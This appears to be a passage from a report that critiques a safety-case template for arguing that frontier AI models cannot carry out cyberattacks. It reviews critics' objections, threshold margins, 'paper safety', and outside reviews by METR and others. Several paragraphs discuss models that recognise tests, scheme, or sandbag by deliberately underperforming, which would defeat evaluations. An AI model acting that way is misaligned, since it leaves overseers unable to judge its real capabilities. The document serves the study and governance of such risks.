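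Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagine a robotics company that wants to use a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5, and ask whether the company could rely on Google DeepMind's argument that the model is unable to scheme. They criticize that argument and do not cite the template, but most of their criticisms also apply to the template.

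Google's case rests on two claims, that the model lacks stealth and that it lacks situational awareness. The same kind of proxy test supports both, so a flaw in the method could undermine both. The critics rate this problem as high in severity. They give the same rating to the risk that a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, and to the risk that tools, memory and accumulated context give the deployed model abilities the tested one lacked. They also note that the tests of situational awareness included no measures against sandbagging.

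The template's tests of discovery and exploitation have a similar weakness, since both consist of capture-the-flag challenges. Goemans and colleagues partly answer the objection by also proposing experiments with human participants. In Assurance 2.0, a second piece of evidence counts for more when the first gave no reason to expect it. By that standard, a human experiment adds more than another suite of challenges, although neither would detect a model that deliberately underperformed in both settings.

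Barrett, Bloomfield and their co-authors think inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable models, and cite the stealth and situational awareness in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agent and Hugging Face. They would drop the inability branch from the robotics company's case and rely on controls, such as code review and physical limits on the robots, but they have not yet gathered evidence that those controls work. They also say a genuine inability case would be very useful to companies that build on someone else's model, if a developer could supply one.

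### Can cautious thresholds absorb the error?

The best defence of the template is that testers need not elicit everything a model can do. If the threshold is low enough, a model can do better in the real world than it did on the test and still not be dangerous. This can be checked against the invented scores in the worked example, where an apprentice solved 18 of the 40 discovery challenges and the model, working as an agent, solved 9.

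The defence works against an attacker who could improve the agent by 40%, about as much as Wei and colleagues did. The model that solved 9 challenges would then solve between 12 and 13, still well below 18. A developer could build in this margin by dividing 18 by 1.4 and treating a measured score of 13 or more as too high. The model that solved 9 would still pass, but one that solved 15 would now fail, although it would have passed under the original threshold.

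A margin works less well when nobody knows how large it should be. A gain like that of Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench would add between 7 and 8 challenges out of 40, raising the agent's score from 9 to about 16.5. To allow for such a gain, the developer would have to lower the threshold to about 10. For a gain like GPT-5.5's, a threshold of 17 would be enough. The developer can find out which figure is closer only by doing the longer runs, and it can then use the higher scores directly. After that, it needs a margin only for gains beyond its largest token budget, but McFadyen and colleagues found no model whose capture-the-flag scores had levelled off even at 50 million tokens.

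For D8.1 and D8.2, the developer has even less evidence, because it cannot measure the effect of a technique or dataset it has never seen. Goemans and colleagues recommend caution here but give no method for deciding how much. A margin also does not protect against sandbagging, because a model that deliberately underperforms can score any amount below its true ability.

A developer could respond by setting the threshold very low, but it would then have to build safeguards for some models that could not have done the harm anyway. That may be a reasonable burden for a company with a strong model and good safeguards, but it is a heavy one for a developer that releases its model's weights and so cannot rely on safeguards.

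## Do safety cases become box-ticking, and who checks them?

A developer could follow every step of the template and still produce a document that changes nothing. Safety engineers call it "paper safety" when a company writes a safety case as a bureaucratic exercise, to confirm that its system is safe instead of finding out whether it is. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan warn that this could happen with safety cases for frontier AI. They work on safety assurance and law at the University of York and are among the few critics who name the template. They count it among "alignment safety cases", an odd label for an argument about human hackers, and most of their criticism concerns that literature as a whole.

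### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues make only one specific objection to the template, which is that C2.2, the claim about novel attacks, has no argument connecting it to its evidence. In CAE, an argument has to explain why someone who accepts the evidence should also accept the claim. Goemans and colleagues put the evidence about monitoring, revision and emergency shutdown directly beneath C2.2.

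The objection is correct, and the omission weakens the argument itself. A written emergency protocol shows that the developer has a plan. To conclude that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk, a reader must also believe that the developer would notice an attack and carry out the plan before serious harm occurred. Without an argument for that, a developer could seem to satisfy C2.2 by attaching a few policy documents. Goemans and colleagues recognized this weakness, since they list harm that outpaces monitoring as a defeater. In their 2025 paper, Barrett, Fox and colleagues repaired the flaw by writing out the missing steps, with time limits.

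Feakins and colleagues also object that safety cases for AI justify a release after the fact. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and revise it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the planes didn't crash in tests. A developer that tests a finished model, finds no problem and declares it safe has skipped most of this work.

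Goemans and colleagues limit the template to deployment decisions, and say in a footnote that assurance about earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model, is also important. They thought that a comprehensive case covering a model's whole lifecycle was not feasible in 2024, and they expected safety cases for more capable systems to inform decisions about training. However, a developer that used the template as written might learn that its model was too capable only after paying to train it, and would then have a strong motive to find the argument for safety convincing.

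It is less clear how far the comparison with aircraft applies. An engineer can calculate a wing's load limit from its design, but nobody can reliably predict a model's hacking ability from its training plan. An inability argument also usually relies on the model's weakness, which often nobody designed, rather than on a safety feature. Development records could still help. If they showed that the developer had kept attack code out of the training data, that would be a reason to expect inability, independent of the tests, although general programming skill might still enable the model to carry out attacks.

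Feakins and colleagues want developers to adopt tools such as the hazard log, a running record of possible sources of harm that helps managers assign someone to deal with each. They also want a named "risk owner" to decide whether to accept the risk that remains. This would improve on the template, which does not say who may accept an unresolved defeater. But their sample argument, about deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction, relies on published research, not the records of a real model. Nobody yet knows whether it would prevent paper safety any better than the template.

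### Does writing a safety case bias the writer?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worries about safety cases in general, not this template in particular. He expects that writing a safety case will harm researchers' judgement because they set out to argue that a model is safe. He would prefer them to concentrate on collecting evidence about the risks. He also suspects that some people are building tests that could support a safety case if the results were reassuring, but would change nobody's plans if the results were alarming.

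The template could become a box-ticking exercise because the developer starts with the conclusion and then looks for support. For example, a developer that needs C8.1 to be true may decide that its elicitation has reached diminishing returns sooner than a sceptic would. Listing defeaters helps counter this bias, but the person listing them may also want the argument to succeed.

Joshua Clymer would rather see companies publish risk reports, but he has found that working on safety cases improved his own thinking. It made him consider, for instance, that a model might misbehave too rarely for tests to reveal but often enough to do harm once it is widely used. The template's authors hoped that explicit reasoning would expose disagreements, and in the dispute over C2.2 it did. Feakins and colleagues could see that an argument was missing only because the template sets out claims, arguments and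 evidence separately. Still, writing the argument down had not stopped the template's seven authors from leaving the gap, and an outsider had to point it out.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI, one of which was for companies to share safety cases with a regulator. Some of the experts worried that this would become a "box-checking exercise" without proper enforcement, and several thought that companies would withhold details by calling them proprietary. The survey paper is dated 14 November 2024, two days after Goemans and colleagues submitted theirs, so the experts were not responding to the template.

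The remark is weak evidence against safety cases in particular. Uuk and colleagues summarise the written comments without saying how many people made each one. Their table also describes sharing safety cases in exactly the same words as a different measure, transparent governance. This may be a copying error, but it makes it harder to know what the experts had in mind. The experts also feared that risk assessments and risk thresholds could turn into box-ticking and that outside assessments could become "rubber stamps", so their worry seems to apply to any safety measure that a company can satisfy with paperwork.

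The experts surveyed rated third-party audits before release highly. Between 62% and 87% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that such audits would be effective, and almost two-thirds put them among their ten preferred measures. But they had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator oversaw them. Box-ticking occurs when those assumptions fail, so the ratings don't settle whether safety cases become box-ticking. Only 8% of the experts worked in industry, so the companies that would be audited had little say in the ratings.

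### What outside review does the template require?

Goemans and colleagues say that independent reviewers should examine the developer's elicitation report and transcripts of individual test runs. They are less firm about other checks. Outsiders can validate the choice of test tasks, and may also check the risk models, the kinds of evaluation and the results. The developer may cite an audit against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as indirect evidence of careful elicitation. To show that it has identified all the major areas of risk, the developer would typically rely on third parties, including government bodies.

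The complaint that nobody outside the company checks inability arguments is mostly about practice and enforcement. It also applies partly to the template, since a developer could use its own experts to meet most of the softer requests. Goemans and colleagues don't say who appoints the reviewers or what happens when a reviewer disagrees. If a reviewer of the worked example thought the apprentice threshold should be 10 instead of 18, the template would not oblige the developer to accept the lower figure.

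### An outside review of Google's inability case

No one appears to have published an outside review of a cyber inability case for a real model, which is unsurprising because no developer seems to have published such a case in the template's form. The nearest example is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026), which uses Assurance 2.0 to examine Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming.

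Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google, which clarified the top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. They praised the case as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model. They then set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the argument. This directly addresses the problem that worries Greenblatt.

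Several of the gaps the reviewers found concern the case's purpose and scope. They could not tell whether Google had used it to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. Google had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Google also had not specified whether the "model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 people. Google had listed defeaters of its own but had not explained why the remaining risks were acceptable.

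The reviewers also disputed a central premise of Google's argument, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google infers from this that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. The reviewers cite two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case a single change got past ordinary controls without anyone hiding anything, so a model with the same access might not need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm.

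Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike outage exceeded that threshold, but it was an accident, so it does not show how easily someone could do such damage on purpose. It is still enough to refute the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm.

The reviewers concluded that Google's test evidence moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on these particular tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in deployment. They considered quantifying this support with the Assurance 2.0 measure but decided that the inputs were too subjective. The two reviewers who tried the exercise found it useful for examining the evidence, though its outputs were of little direct use.

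The developer of a cyber case would face the same questions and would have to say what "unacceptable" means, which tools the model has and who may use it. Goemans and colleagues say that a real case should specify the deployment context, for example whether the developer will release the weights. A reviewer could also look for a counter-example to the assumption that a model which fails at the easiest attacks will fail at harder ones.

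A large developer could manage such a review, since six people working full time could do four person-months of work in about three weeks. But those four person-months covered only one round, and did not include Google answering the objections or the reviewers looking again. The reviewers leave open how many rounds a proper review would need and whether companies under commercial pressure would wait for that many.

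### Who chooses the reviewers, and what may they see?

Barrett, Bloomfield and their fellow reviewers examined Google's safety case on their own initiative, which made them independent but left them with little more than public documents. METR has had closer access to Anthropic, but it reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are not safety cases, and its reviews have covered misalignment and automated research, not hacking.

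In October 2026 Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. In effect, they found an inability argument more persuasive than the company's safeguards or alignment training. Two weeks later came METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. The terms of the three reviews differed:

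| Review | What the reviewers saw | The company's say over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, on Google | Public documents and a clarification of the top-level claim | Could comment on a draft |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, on Anthropic | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| METR, on Anthropic, November 2026 | A private version of the Risk Report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

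METR's access grew because Anthropic decided to extend it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Kanehiro Akinai reports in the Japanese news article *Anthropic gives six people at METR employee-level access* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, but that company still chooses them.

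In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges wrote in September, after Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that the two are too close. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no cash from the companies for its work but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges considers a valuable benefit.

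METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". But this criticism does not resolve Gyges's further objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

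Giving reviewers more access also brings risks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They recommend precautions such as logging which files a reviewer opens and limiting each reviewer's access by role. These precautions would matter a great deal in a cyber case, because the transcripts Goemans and colleagues want reviewers to read may show a model finding and exploiting the kinds of flaws found in real systems.

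### Can a reviewer block a release?

Homewood and colleagues, who include Jonas Schuett, one of the template's authors, propose that an outside firm check whether a developer follows its own frontier safety framework. They distinguish this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. In the template's worked example, a compliance reviewer could confirm that the developer ran all 40 discovery challenges and applied the threshold of 18. Only an adequacy reviewer would ask whether 18 was the right threshold. A compliance review can therefore catch broken commitments, but it would do little about a weak inability argument that the developer had followed faithfully.

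Their proposal has three versions, which differ in how demanding they are. In the weakest, an accounting firm looks at documents such as organisation charts, the developer announces publicly that a review took place, and a finding of non-compliance delays nothing. The firm could easily end up signing off on safety that exists only on paper. In the most demanding version, an accounting firm and subject experts also examine technical systems every year, and the developer publishes a summary. The developer also delays certain actions until it complies in key areas, but even this delay is voluntary, because the paper deals with reviews that companies choose to commission.

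METR's reviews have come too late to delay the models they discuss. The review published on 5 November 2026 covered models as they stood on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. Reviewers may have more influence on the documents they review. In March 2026 METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one. If METR's comments prompted the changes, they influenced the report but not the model's release.

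A participant in a preliminary workshop for the survey by Uuk and colleagues wrote that third-party audits are "only powerful if acceptable risk is defined" and if someone prevents the release of models that fail. Goemans and colleagues leave others to define acceptable risk. Preventing a release would require a regulator with the power to do so, or a developer that had agreed in advance to be bound by a reviewer's verdict.
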